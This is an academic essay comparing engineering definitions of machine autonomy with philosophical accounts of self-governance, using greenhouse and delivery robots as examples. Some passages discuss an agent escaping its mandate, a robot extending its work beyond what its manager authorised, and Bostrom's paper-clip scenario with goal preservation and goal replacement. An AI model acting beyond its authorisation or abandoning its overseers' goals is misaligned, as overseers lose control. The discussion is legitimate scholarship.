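The greenhouse robot's programmers could replace the hunger variable with a rule: if the charge is below 40 per cent, go to the charger; otherwise, water the driest bed. The robot would do the same things at the same times, but going to the charger would now look like a subgoal, a step towards the designers' aim of keeping the robot running. It is hard to believe that the robot was autonomous before the edit and not afterwards.

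Luck and colleagues could reply that the edit removed something real, because a motivation, unlike a goal, doesn't specify a state of affairs. This is plausible for greed, which has no obvious point of satisfaction. But the robot's hunger is 100 minus its charge, so it is satisfied when the battery is full, which is a state of affairs. The same is true of any motivation that a program computes from a sensor with a similar formula.

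A thermostat could also count as an autonomous agent under the definition. In their review of psychology, Luck and colleagues describe a drive as an internal signal that an organism has departed from a balance it needs to maintain. If a room is at 25 degrees and the setting is 20, the thermostat's circuit registers an excess of 5. We could call that excess a motivation, set its threshold at zero, and store one goal, to cool the room. The thermostat would then have both a goal and a motivation. To exclude it, the definition would need a further condition, such as having several goals to weigh against each other.

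"Generate" is also too strong a word for what the greenhouse robot does. The robot determines when to pursue a goal, but it retrieves one that its programmers stored, which is closer to choosing a goal than to creating one. The programmers' involvement may not rule out autonomy, since people also get many of their goals from outside.

Luck and colleagues write that an agent either can or cannot generate its goals, and note in brackets that they are ignoring possible degrees of goal generation. For example, one robot might choose between two stored goals and another among two thousand. A more capable robot might compose goals that nobody had stored, and one more capable still might alter its own motivations. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, treats autonomy as a spectrum. He reserves "strong autonomy" for systems that can set and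 revise both their goals and their values, which requires a function for restructuring the part of the system that evaluates actions. The greenhouse robot has no such function, so by his definition it would be only weakly autonomous.

Luck and colleagues hold the absolute view, claiming that autonomy is independent of the task and that it is all or nothing. The aside about degrees weakens only the second claim. A person's height, for example, comes in degrees but doesn't depend on what she is doing.

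If goal generation does come in degrees, it needs to be measured, which is difficult. *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence* treats autonomy as generating goals and tasks without explicit instruction. But at its "General" stage, it evaluates self-awareness, explainability, and secure and trustworthy behaviour. A system could do well on all of these while working only on tasks people assigned it.

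### Choosing among goals

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, think a dog seems autonomous and a chess computer doesn't because of the kinds of goals the dog has, even though the computer is far better at an intellectual task. They reject the explanation that dogs are unpredictable or undetermined, because on what they call the standard scientific view, a dog obeys the laws of physics as strictly as a computer does.

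Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that creating goals can't be the test of autonomy. A deterministic system can get a new goal only by taking it in from outside or by constructing it as a subgoal of one it already has. Either way, its initial structure determines which goals it will ever have, so none of them is truly new. If autonomy required truly new goals, no deterministic system could be autonomous, including dogs. Acquiring goals after being switched on is not enough either. The operating system UNIX acquires a goal whenever a user starts a process, and most people wouldn't call UNIX autonomous. A program that produced goals at random would generate them internally, but Covrigaru and Lindsay don't consider that enough to make it autonomous.

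On this view, autonomy requires several top-level goals, meaning goals that are not steps towards other goals, and the ability to select among them. A person who chooses between watching television at home and going out to a film decides autonomously, even if she had both options in mind beforehand. A chess computer has a single top-level goal, so it has nothing to choose between at that level.

Covrigaru and Lindsay also think that some of a system's goals should be homeostatic, meaning that the system maintains a condition instead of finishing a job. A mother who asks her child to wash the dishes in the sink sets a goal that ends when the sink is empty. But if a butler tells a new maid to keep clean dishes in the cupboard, the goal never ends, because people keep using the dishes. Covrigaru and Lindsay think that homeostatic goals keep a system going over time, and that pursuing goals continually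 adds to our impression that it is autonomous.

Their theory avoids the puzzle about the charger. Covrigaru and Lindsay could describe what Luck and colleagues call the robot's hunger as the homeostatic goal of keeping the battery charged. The robot chooses between this goal and looking after the plants, and it doesn't matter who supplied either one. However, the theory depends on a firm distinction between top-level goals and subgoals, which isn't always available. If we say the robot has one overall goal, to keep the greenhouse running, then charging and watering are both subgoals, and the robot has only one top-level goal, like the chess computer. Covrigaru and Lindsay may not mind this, because they think autonomy comes in degrees and depends on how we describe a system. Their theory is therefore not a version of the absolute view, although both are about the system's goals rather than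 its success at a particular task.

### Changing the goal, or escaping authority over it

The ISO/IEC standard defines a system as autonomous if it can change its goal or its intended domain of use by itself. The definition doesn't depend on where the goal came from, so a machine given its goal by a person could still be autonomous if it could change that goal. Being able to change only its domain would also be enough. The greenhouse robot would qualify if it could begin watering the flower beds outside without anyone's involvement, even if its only goal was always to keep plants healthy.

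The same standard defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives". An autonomous AI system would therefore be able to abandon the objectives people had defined for it. The two definitions are compatible if the system starts with those objectives and changes them later, but the standard's idea of autonomy is still far from its idea of ordinary AI. The standard describes AI systems as designed with varying levels of *automation*, not autonomy.

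Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, bases autonomy on authority. On his account, an agent must at least have perception, intent, some way of weighing what matters in a situation, constraint, and feedback. A thermostat doesn't qualify. An agent is *delegated* if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation that states what it may do on that person's behalf and that the person can revoke. If nobody holds one, the agent is *autonomous*, even if all its goals originally came from outside.

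Ferreira separates the mandate from ownership. An autonomous agent still has an owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. If a customer holds the mandate over an agent that a vendor operates, the customer can end the agent's authority to act and the vendor can shut it down. An owner's power to shut an agent down therefore doesn't make the agent delegated. Ferreira wants every agent to have an identifiable owner with this power, for accountability.

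Ferreira's distinction is useful to anyone who needs to know whose instructions an agent should follow, but it doesn't separate kinds of machine. Two identical programs could differ in autonomy because only one has a customer. An agent could also become autonomous with no change to its code, because the last person with a mandate gave it up. On the absolute view, autonomy was supposed to depend on something inside the agent, but Ferreira's mandate is a relation between the agent and other people.

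### The greenhouse robot under four criteria

Variations on the greenhouse robot show how the four criteria differ. The original robot chooses among fifty stored goals according to its two motivations. It can't change the motivations, add new goals or leave the greenhouse. The nursery's manager has authorised it to look after the plants and can withdraw that authority at any time. Every version is assumed to meet Ferreira's minimum conditions for agency.

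In a second version, the manager permanently gives up her authority over the robot, but the nursery still owns it and could switch it off. Nothing in the robot changes. In a third, she keeps her authority, but an update lets the robot extend its work to other gardens without anyone's approval or oversight. In a fourth, the programmers remove the motivations and all fifty goals. They assign the robot one job, potting ten thousand seedlings, and connect it to the mains so it has no battery to look after. The manager then gives up her authority, as in the second version.

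| Version of the robot | Luck and colleagues | Covrigaru and Lindsay | ISO/IEC | Ferreira |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Autonomous | Fairly autonomous | Not autonomous | Delegated |
| Nobody holds a mandate | Autonomous | Fairly autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| Can extend its domain | Autonomous | Fairly autonomous | Autonomous | Delegated |
| One assigned job, no mandate | Not autonomous | Barely autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |

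The last row contains the sharpest disagreement. The potting robot has a single goal, which it didn't produce and can't change or replace. Ferreira still classes it as autonomous because nobody has the authority to call it off. The third row is almost the reverse. ISO/IEC classes a robot that starts work in the neighbour's garden as autonomous, while Ferreira considers it still a delegated agent that has gone beyond what its manager authorised.

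The ISO/IEC verdicts in the table are based on the assumption that the robot's goal is to look after the greenhouse plants. If its goal at a given moment is instead to water a bed, it modifies its goal whenever it leaves to charge, so even the original version is autonomous. The Covrigaru and Lindsay verdicts also depend on how we describe the robot's goals, because it would rate as less autonomous if we described charging and watering as parts of one job.

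Luck and colleagues rank the versions the same way as Covrigaru and Lindsay, although the two groups disagree about whether autonomous agents create goals. Their rankings agree because "generation" in SMART amounts to selecting from a stored list, so in practice the criterion in both theories is whether a system can select among goals. A machine that composed goals nobody had stored would better test the difference between the theories. Covrigaru and Lindsay would presumably say that it had only built subgoals or responded to new inputs.

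### Could a machine change its final goals?

No version of the robot can replace its motivations. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) thinks this is the ability that matters. He follows Kant, who defined autonomy as the capacity to give oneself the law, and calls a machine fully autonomous if it can decide for itself what its ultimate goal or principle will be. He discusses a model by Witkowski and Stathis in which agents set their own goals. A preference ordering that the agents did not choose determines those goals, so he regards them as subordinate. SMART's motivations have the same role as the preference ordering, so the same objection applies.

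Totschnig doesn't claim that anyone can build a fully autonomous machine today. He argues only that such a machine is possible, against a position he attributes to Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others who have written about the long-term risks of AI. He calls their reasoning the finality argument:

1. A rational agent judges every possible action by how well it serves the agent's current final goal.
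2. If the agent replaced that goal, it would be less likely to achieve it.
3. So a rational agent will never choose to replace its final goal.

Suppose a program's final goal is to make paper clips, and it considers switching to stamps. It predicts that it will make a million clips if it keeps its goal, and a thousand clips and a great many stamps if it switches. It keeps the goal because it judges both outcomes by its current goal, which gives stamps no value. The result is the same whether the goal is sensible or absurd. This worries Bostrom, who imagines a superintelligent machine converting the universe into paper clips. It also gives him and others some hope, since a machine with the goal of serving humanity would keep that goal too.

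An obvious objection is that people change the direction of their lives and seem no less rational for it. Defenders of the argument answer that people never had a well-defined final goal, because evolution left them with competing impulses. Totschnig grants that this may sometimes be right, and bases his case on how a machine's goals depend on its beliefs.

A machine's goals depend on its beliefs partly because it uses those beliefs to interpret them. Totschnig takes an example from Steve Petersen. Suppose the paper-clip machine has used up all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, to make clip-shaped objects. It is unclear whether those objects are still paper clips, since nobody can use them as such. A machine that decided they weren't would stop before it reached that point. Stating the goal in technical language doesn't remove the difficulty, because technical language relies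 on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. If someone in the eighteenth century had asked us to collect phlogiston, which chemists then thought was released by burning, we would have to either declare the goal impossible or work out what the person would have wanted had they known better. Totschnig concludes that a machine that keeps learning will reinterpret its goal in ways nobody can predict, and that for practical purposes this is full autonomy.

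That conclusion seems too strong. A cook who learns that a mushroom is poisonous changes her recipe but still aims to feed her guests. Likewise, a machine that reinterprets "paper clip" may still be pursuing the goal it was given, so surprising behaviour doesn't show that it has adopted a new one.

Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, including that a goal is valid only because it promotes some value. It would then adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised. He claims that this holds on each of the main theories of where values come from: the objective world, reason, evolution, or the subject's own will.

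The main question is whether a machine would give up a goal if it understood that the goal lacked justification. People can see that little justifies collecting bottle tops and still collect them. A paper-clip machine might likewise know everything about human values, agree that its goal was pointless by those values, and go on making paper clips because nothing in it responded to that conclusion. Totschnig assumes that a general intelligence would respond to it. The people he criticises would deny this, because they think that what an agent believes is separate from what it ultimately pursues. The regress that troubled Luck and colleagues also arises here. If a goal needs a value behind it, we can ask what is behind the value. Unless the regress is endless, it stops at something the machine did not choose for a further reason.

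The finality argument has weaknesses that don't depend on Totschnig's view of values. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a computer scientist's reply, points out that the argument assumes a perfect reasoner. A real machine predicts the results of its actions with an imperfect model, so it could change its goal without having foreseen this. If its time or memory is limited, its designers may also have it accept the first action that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, and an action that alters its goal could be good enough. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that a machine might even have a motive to change its goals, in order to cooperate and bargain better. For example, others might trade only with a machine that really valued keeping its promises.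 If the paper-clip machine came to value this and gained a lot of wire as a result, it might end up with more clips than if it had refused, which would make step 2 false.

Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires changing one's final goal. She imagines a machine that always serves humanity but takes up and drops narrower goals as needed, such as making paper clips until there are enough. Many people would call it fully autonomous judging by its behaviour, and she sees no clear reason to disagree merely because its highest goal is fixed. A person who devoted her whole life to justice would be in the same position. Totschnig could answer that autonomy depends on the ability to reconsider one's final goal, whether or not one ever uses it.

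Each side accuses the other of using the wrong model to picture future machines. According to Totschnig, defenders of the finality argument imagine advanced AI as a scaled-up version of today's programs, which carry out whatever task they receive. The defenders, in turn, warn against attributing human traits to machines. Segerdahl (2022) suspects, though he says he may be wrong, that projecting human self-images onto future AI has become a norm in this discussion, so that participants argue only about which image to project.

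Even if a machine did replace its final goal, this would not show that it governed itself. Suppose the greenhouse robot permanently stopped looking after plants. It might have examined the reasons for plant care and rejected them, which is what Totschnig has in mind. Or a memory failure might have set the strength of its plant-care goal to zero. Its final goals would have changed in either case, but nobody would say that the memory failure was the robot's decision.

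## How does this differ from human self-governance?

To distinguish a robot that decided to give up plant care from one that broke down, we need to explain what makes a change of goals an agent's own doing. Philosophers have asked this question about people. Suppose one woman stops drinking because she thinks she should, and another stops because a hypnotist has made her averse to alcohol. They behave the same way, but most people would say the hypnotist's subject did not govern herself.

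Self-governance is the capacity to choose the ends and principles one acts on. John Christman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), distinguishes this kind of autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns whether people can do what they want, without obstacles and with enough resources, while autonomy concerns whether the wants that move them are their own. By this distinction, goal-relative autonomy in a machine is closer to freedom than to human autonomy, because Antsaklis's definition requires only that a system achieve its goals and does not specify whose goals they are.

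Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, conclude that engineers use "autonomy" descriptively, while its use for humans is normative, concerning how people ought to act or be treated. For example, doctors need an autonomous patient's consent before they operate, but calling a vacuum cleaner autonomous doesn't create any obligations toward it.

### Kant and self-legislation

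Kant, whose definition Totschnig borrows, thought people govern themselves when their own reason sets the principles they act on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that he starts from maxims, the personal principles behind what people do. A maxim can become a moral law only if any rational being would will it, whatever its circumstances.

A man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay, though he knows he can't. His maxim is to make false promises whenever he is short of money. If everyone acted on it, lenders would stop believing such promises and his own would get him nothing, so he can't will the maxim as a law for everyone. If he gives up the plan because his own reason forbids it, he is autonomous, since he obeys a law he has given himself. Kant would call him heteronomous if he gave it up only because his priest told him to, since the law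 would then come from outside.

Kant also treats feelings, habits and inclinations as outside influences, so a man who repays his banker only because he likes her is heteronomous too. In Luck and colleagues' theory of goal generation in software, autonomous agents generate goals from motivations such as greed. But for Kant, a person who robs a bank out of greed is not governing himself, even if the greed is entirely his own.

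Kant excluded inclinations for a metaphysical reason. He thought that everything we can observe about ourselves obeys the causal laws of nature, and that we can't observe our freedom but have to assume it in order to act morally. If so, no inspection of a brain or a circuit could establish whether a person or machine was autonomous. Contemporary Kantians mostly drop this metaphysics. Thomas Hill, for example, suggests reading the exclusion of inclinations as a claim about what ought to count as a reason for acting. That version is easier to apply to a machine, since we could at least ask what the machine treats as a reason.

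Recent philosophers of autonomy mostly write about personal autonomy, which need not involve morality. They ask whether someone who becomes a banker or takes up smoking does so for her own reasons.

### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin began the modern discussion in the 1970s. They wanted to know which decisions deserve protection from well-meaning interference, and answered that a decision deserves it when it is rooted in the person's own values and commitments. They explained this with a hierarchy of desires:

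1. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette.
2. A second-order desire is about a first-order desire. A smoker might wish that she didn't want cigarettes.
3. A second-order volition is the wish that a particular first-order desire should be the one that moves her to act.
4. A person is autonomous with respect to an action if the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by.

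On one view, a person acts autonomously when she accepts the desire that moves her to act. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing her craving didn't move her is not autonomous, but one who is content with her craving is, even if she couldn't have resisted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that on strict versions of this view, a drug addict who has no objection to her addiction is autonomous too. It doesn't matter on these versions where her higher-order attitudes came from or whether they are sensible.

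The best-known objection, which Gary Watson raised in 1975, is that the hierarchy has no natural top. If a desire is the smoker's own because she endorses it, we can ask what makes the endorsement her own. If the answer is a third-order desire, that desire would need a fourth-order desire to make it hers, and so on without end. If something other than a higher desire makes the endorsement hers, the hierarchy does not explain her autonomy.

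Frankfurt replied that the series can end in a decisive commitment, which a person makes without reservation and with no sense that she has reason to deliberate further. Similarly, someone who has added up a restaurant bill twice and has no remaining doubt could add it up again, but stopping isn't arbitrary, even though she may have made a mistake. Frankfurt adds that a decisive commitment settles a conflict within the person and constrains her later decisions, so in making it she determines what she will be like.

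Frankfurt's condition of wholeheartedness explains why a person can reasonably stop reflecting, but not why the desires she ends up with are her own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hypnotist could interfere with someone's second-order desires as easily as with her first-order ones. A good enough hypnotist could presumably make her wholehearted too. The condition also seems too strict for people who never resolve their conflicts. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that ambivalence is often unavoidable for people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions, and it would be strange to conclude that they don't govern themselves.

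A programmer could also easily copy the hierarchy by giving the greenhouse robot a second table that marks each of its motivations "approved" or "not approved" and blocks the ones without approval. The table would do roughly what second-order volitions do, but few people would think the robot had begun to govern itself. Frankfurt could answer that a table entry is not a desire, but then whether the robot has any desires would matter more than how they are arranged.

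### How a desire came about

Christman's own account is historical. He thinks that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how she came to have it, not only on her state of mind at one moment. Formosa (2021) summarises a later version in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, in which people are autonomous when they act from values they would not revise if they became aware of the influences behind those values.

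To apply this to the two women who stopped drinking, we imagine each of them learning how her aversion to alcohol arose. The woman who thought about her health and her family would presumably keep her aversion, while the hypnotist's subject might well disown hers. Historical accounts also require the reflection itself to be free of distorting influences, since otherwise the hypnotist could have made his subject approve of hypnosis. They can therefore reply to the regress objection that the first woman's reflection is her own because of how it came about, so it doesn't need the approval of a further desire.

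It is hard to say which influences distort. Listing hypnosis, brainwashing and addiction doesn't explain what is wrong with them. The account also gives no clear answer in some cases. A woman whose parents forced her to practise the piano for years may love playing and still resent what they did. She endorses her desire to play but not how she acquired it, and it isn't obvious which should count.

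Someone may freely choose a life of obedience, for example by joining a religious order. Some philosophers think she is then no longer autonomous, no matter how she made the choice, because others now control what she does. In his entry, Christman objects that this view would reserve autonomy for ways of life that a particular theorist finds acceptable. If he is right, a person can obey others and still govern herself, so a machine's obedience doesn't by itself show that it lacks autonomy.

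All three accounts explain why the memory failure in the greenhouse was not a decision. The robot did not adopt a principle or endorse any change, and it had no values by which to accept or reject what happened to its memory.

### The smoker who governs the rest of her life

Philosophers also use "autonomous" in a relative way. Global autonomy belongs to a person as a whole, while local autonomy is relative to a particular trait, motive, value or action. Christman gives the example of an addicted smoker who runs her own life in general but can't control her smoking. She is globally autonomous but not locally autonomous about smoking.

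Autonomy can therefore be relative for people as well as machines, but the two relative uses measure different things. Suppose the smoker always manages to get cigarettes, even at midnight, in snow, in a city she doesn't know, and never needs help. Her goal-relative autonomy is very high with respect to obtaining cigarettes, but her local autonomy is low with respect to her craving, because she would rather it didn't move her. An engineer who tested only how well she achieved the goal would not detect her low local autonomy.

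Global autonomy seems more like a property that a person either has or lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its minimal form basic autonomy, the status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. A theory of basic autonomy has to include most adults, because other people's duties toward them depend on whether they have it. A parent may overrule a small child about bedtime, but a neighbour may not overrule an adult. Ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves, means being completely authentic and free of manipulation. A person's abilities can thus vary by degree while she simply counts, in law and morality, as an adult who may decide for herself.

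### The courier and the delivery robot

Suppose a pharmacy sends some parcels by delivery robot and others by human courier. The robot and the courier each receive an address, find their own way around roadworks and hand over the parcel without help. Under Antsaklis's definition, they are equally autonomous with respect to delivering parcels on those streets. Both also act on someone else's behalf, which the philosopher Deborah Johnson and her co-authors call "acting for" agency. Tollon discusses this term in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, a critique of their work.

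A person can abandon a task she was given, for good or bad reasons. Suppose a courier is delivering a box of sedatives when a neighbour tells her that the man who ordered them is drugging his elderly mother. She thinks it over, keeps the box and calls the police. On another evening she might abandon a delivery because she is tired of the rain.

Robots can turn back too. The pharmacy could have its robot return to the depot whenever a parcel leaks or the recipient has no identification. In that case, though, the specified goal was to deliver intact parcels to people with identification, and turning back serves it. The courier can turn back even when delivering the parcel is exactly what the pharmacy wants. To do this on the strength of her own judgement, she needs several things that goal-relative autonomy doesn't require:

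- ends besides the errand, such as paying her rent, getting home to her son and not helping a poisoner;
- the ability to judge by those ends whether the errand is worth doing, as well as how to do it;
- the ability to act on that judgement by refusing the errand or leaving the job;
- the ability to reconsider her other ends as well, for instance if she comes to think that she has cared too much about money.

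Formosa lists similar abilities among the competencies human autonomy depends on, including reflecting critically on one's values, adopting ends and imagining oneself as different. He adds attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust, since people who think their judgement is worthless are unlikely to act on it.

These abilities can make the courier *less* autonomous with respect to the pharmacy's goal. If she and the robot each carry 100 parcels, and she refuses to deliver two on principle while the robot delivers all 100, a tester would have to record her refusals as failures and the robot as more reliable. Self-governance is therefore not the top of the scale on which engineers rank machines. Even if the pharmacy improved its robot until it could handle every street and every kind of weather, the robot might be no closer to judging whether an errand should be done.

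Tollon reports a related comparison by Johnson and Keith Miller between a traffic light and an officer directing traffic. The two perform the same function but are not morally the same. The comparison is a good reason not to infer self-governance from the performance of a task. It doesn't show that no machine could govern itself, because nobody designed traffic lights to weigh one goal against another.

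### Does it matter who supplied the ends?

An obvious explanation of the difference is that the courier's ends are her own, while designers and operators gave the robot its ends. But the courier didn't choose her ends from nothing either. Her genes gave her a liking for food and company, and her parents taught her that poisoning people is wrong. The argument against the robot therefore applies to her as well:

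1. An agent governs itself only if its ends did not originally come from outside it.
2. The robot's ends came from its designers and operators, so it does not govern itself.
3. The courier's ends came from her genes and upbringing, so she does not govern herself either.

Anyone who thinks the courier governs herself has to reject step 1, but incompatibilists would keep something close to it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, they hold that we don't govern ourselves if events beyond our control causally determine our motives. They think cases of mind control only make this easier to see. But their objection applies to any causal determination, whether or not a person is behind it, so it would count against a determined person as much as against a robot.

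A better version of the objection is that ends can perhaps come from outside, but not from an engineer who chose them for a purpose. Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that this follows from the philosopher Alfred Mele's history-sensitive account of autonomy. In their view, even if robots had all the capacities usually required of a moral agent, their history as engineered products would undermine their autonomy, and with it their responsibility.

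This is the hardest form of the origin objection to answer, because it would apply to a robot identical to the courier in everything except its past. But it needs a relevant difference between engineering and upbringing, and intention alone isn't enough, since parents also shape their children on purpose. The literature on persons suggests a different test, which is whether someone can question the attitudes she was given. Someone whose education left her unable to do so would, in effect, be governed by her "programmers", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Other children absorb just as many values from their parents but can later question them, and we don't say that their parents govern them for life. If the same test applied to machines, a machine that could question what its engineers had put in would pass.

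Hypnosis is also an imperfect model of engineering, because a hypnotist overrides values that his subject already has and could have used to resist him. Engineers who build a new machine, like the parents of a newborn, have no existing values to override. But engineers have far more control over the details than parents do. If someone had designed every one of a person's values so that she would commit a particular crime, many of us would hesitate to say that she chose to commit it. So a designer's role may matter when it is this extensive, but merely having a designer doesn't distinguish the robot from the courier.

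### Being able to revise one's ends

The difference may lie in what an agent can do with its goals once it has them, if it doesn't lie in where they came from. Michael Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on AI ethics, builds on the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of autonomy as control over oneself. Boden scores a system on three aspects of control, each a matter of degree.

Autonomy varies in three respects. The first is how far the system's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. Two identical delivery robots that learn on different streets will respond differently to the same junction. The second is how far those mechanisms are self-generated rather than imposed by a designer. Craig Reynolds simulated birds that each followed simple local rules (keep neither too close to your neighbours nor too far from them, and match their speed). The birds formed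 a flock that steered around obstacles, although no rule described a flock. The third is how far the system can reflect on its own mechanisms and alter them, as people do in conscious thought.

Thermostats, robots and people can all be placed on these axes, so this account, unlike Luck and colleagues', treats autonomy as a matter of degree throughout. It also explains why a better delivery robot may be no closer to the human courier. The robot can learn a thousand more streets, which moves it along the axis of experience, and still be at zero on the axis of reflection.

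Wheeler thinks that Boden's account still falls short of full autonomy, because a fully autonomous agent must be able to arrive at its own life-plan and change it in the light of experience and evidence. He sees a possible mechanism in recent neuroscience. A person's "pro-attitudes" are roughly the higher-order desires, values and beliefs that express what she approves of. Niker, Reiner and Felsen propose that the brain updates them by Bayesian inference, a rule for adjusting the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. AI researchers have long used Bayesian methods, so in principle a machine could do the same.

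The proposal works better for beliefs than for desires. If the courier's bus is late ten times, she has evidence that it will be late tomorrow. It is harder to say what would be evidence for caring less about money. She might learn that money doesn't make people happy, but this would change what she pursues only if she already cared about happiness. Wheeler acknowledges that the proposal also needs an account of the self to say what makes a life-plan the agent's own.

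Self-governance can reasonably require that an agent be able to revise some of its ends in the light of others, which the courier can do and the greenhouse robot can't. It can't require the agent to be able to revise every end, because an agent that suspended all of its ends at once would have nothing left to judge them by. Some philosophers also insist that people can act autonomously from desires so central to their identity that they couldn't will to resist them. For example, a mother who could never bring herself to abandon her child hardly seems less autonomous for it.

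### Acting for reasons

Self-governance also depends on how ends are revised. If a random fault changed the robot's ends every night, they would change more often than any person's, but the robot would not be governing itself. The missing element may be responsiveness to reasons, the ability to understand what counts for and against an action and to act accordingly.

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, develop this idea for machines and reach a surprising conclusion. They complain that definitions such as Franklin and Graesser's, and Luck and d'Inverno's, confuse autonomy with independence. On their own account, an action is behaviour that has two explanations. It has a causal explanation in terms of biology or circuitry, and we can also reasonably explain it by reasons that the agent had. A mosquito's bite and a man's hiccup have causes only. If the man holds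 his breath because he has heard that it stops hiccups, he acts, even though his brain determines what he does. Their argument then runs:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action can't be unethical.

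Step 3 rests on the Kantian thought that if certain reasons justify an act for me, they justify it for anyone in the same position. Hooker and Kim apply this to a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren on non-emergency journeys to save time. If every ambulance did so, drivers would learn to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. The reason for using it therefore defeats itself when everyone acts on it. Designers can't avoid this problem by writing a separate rule for each route and hour, even though each rule would apply too rarely to change how drivers behave, because the machine has to be judged by its real reason, which is to arrive sooner.

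Hooker and Kim conclude that we should worry about machines that are independent of us without being autonomous in this fuller sense. They don't claim that anyone has built a truly autonomous machine, or should. They say that the output of a robot's neural network causes its behaviour but is not a reason for it. To be autonomous, the robot would have to produce reasons that others could test. Printing a plausible reason afterwards would presumably not be enough if that reason had played no part in what the robot did.

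Step 3 is the weak point. "I wanted his phone, and nobody was looking" is an intelligible explanation of a theft, and Hooker and Kim allow that reasons needn't be good or convincing to explain an action. They would answer that the thief's reasoning contradicts itself, since he relies on a system of property that couldn't survive if everyone stole. But he may know this and not care, because he doesn't expect everyone to steal. Their view also implies that a thief isn't exercising agency when he steals, which makes it hard to see why we should blame him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy, by contrast, a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong.

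One can accept steps 1 and 2 without accepting the rest. An agent whose ends and actions are consistent for reasons it can state and reconsider is closer to the courier than an agent that merely runs unsupervised is. It could still be a bad agent, so nobody should count on its autonomy to make it safe.

### Having something at stake

A machine might revise its ends and give coherent reasons without anything mattering to it. Theorists of biological autonomy look for the difference at a more basic level, in how living things sustain themselves. In Francisco Varela's theory of autopoiesis (self-production), as Wheeler describes it, a system is autonomous if it is a network of interdependent processes that together produce and maintain the boundary between it and its surroundings. These processes also determine which disturbances the system can withstand.

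A living cell fits this description. Its chemistry builds its membrane, and without the membrane the chemicals would drift apart and the reactions would stop. The cell therefore has a stake in finding food, because it stops existing if the process fails for long enough. The greenhouse robot's "hunger" is different because the robot stays intact when its battery runs out. It stops moving, but its casing and circuits stay as they were, and the staff can recharge it a month later. Only its usefulness to the nursery depends on its reaching the charger.

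This gives a reason to call some ends a system's own, wherever they came from. Evolution shaped the cell, but the cell itself dies if it gets no food. The idea could also apply to artificial systems, since a laboratory might one day make one that continually rebuilds itself as a cell does.

Varela's technical notion of autonomy is too weak to be an account of self-governance, though, because it includes bacteria, which can't ask whether their ends are worth pursuing. People can also govern themselves in ways that go against their own survival. A prisoner on hunger strike puts a principle ahead of her biological needs, and she may be as clear an example of self-governance as we could find. Wheeler notes that someone would still have to work out how Varela's notion relates to the autonomy that ethicists discuss. It may help explain why anything matters to an agent, but the courier's ability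 to refuse depends on what she can do with the things that matter to her.

### One word or two?

Vincent Müller, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of AI, distinguishes autonomy in robotics, which is relative and comes in degrees, from the stronger kind that grounds responsibility and personhood. Other writers, such as Misselhorn, explicitly adopt the technical sense. She ranks artificial agents by how independently they operate, and says she doesn't mean autonomy in Kant's sense of setting one's own ends.

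Müller's separation fits the courier and the robot well, because the amount of human control each needs doesn't reveal how they differ. But the separation shouldn't rest on the word "gradual", since Boden's account makes the stronger kind gradual too, and local autonomy makes it relative. The two kinds differ in what comes in degrees, which for a person is control over her own ends and for a machine is usually the amount of human involvement. The *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* identifies human involvement as the single scale on which researchers in human-robot interaction have mostly measured autonomy.

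Formosa sees more in common between human and machine autonomy. In his view, both mean governing oneself across a range of significant choices, and both humans and machines gain autonomy by taking on such choices and lose it by handing them to others. But he thinks worries about manipulation, nudging and surveillance apply only to humans, as does the requirement to respect autonomy by seeking consent, because machines are not moral agents, at least for now.

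These differences may go deeper than his list suggests. If someone gives the delivery robot a false map and it goes to the wrong house, the person wronged is the pharmacist or the customer. Someone who lies to the courier to send her to the wrong house also wrongs her, because he has used her judgement against her. Manipulation is a special concern for humans because they have a standpoint of their own that others can subvert. So when Formosa writes that both "self-govern", the word has a weaker meaning for the robot, which chooses routes but has no say in what those choices are for.

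Tollon would rather stop using the moral sense of "autonomy" for machines. He is responding to Johnson, who argues that humans are morally responsible because they choose freely in a way that nothing determines, and that machines can't be moral agents because they lack this freedom. Tollon objects that her argument makes a debate about machines depend on a disputed theory of free will, which philosophers are unlikely to settle soon. He also wants to keep autonomy separate from responsibility. He gives the example of a military drone that a person programs with a target, and that then carries out the strike by itself and kills civilians. Although the drone was autonomous in the engineering sense, the error was human, and nobody would hold the drone morally responsible.

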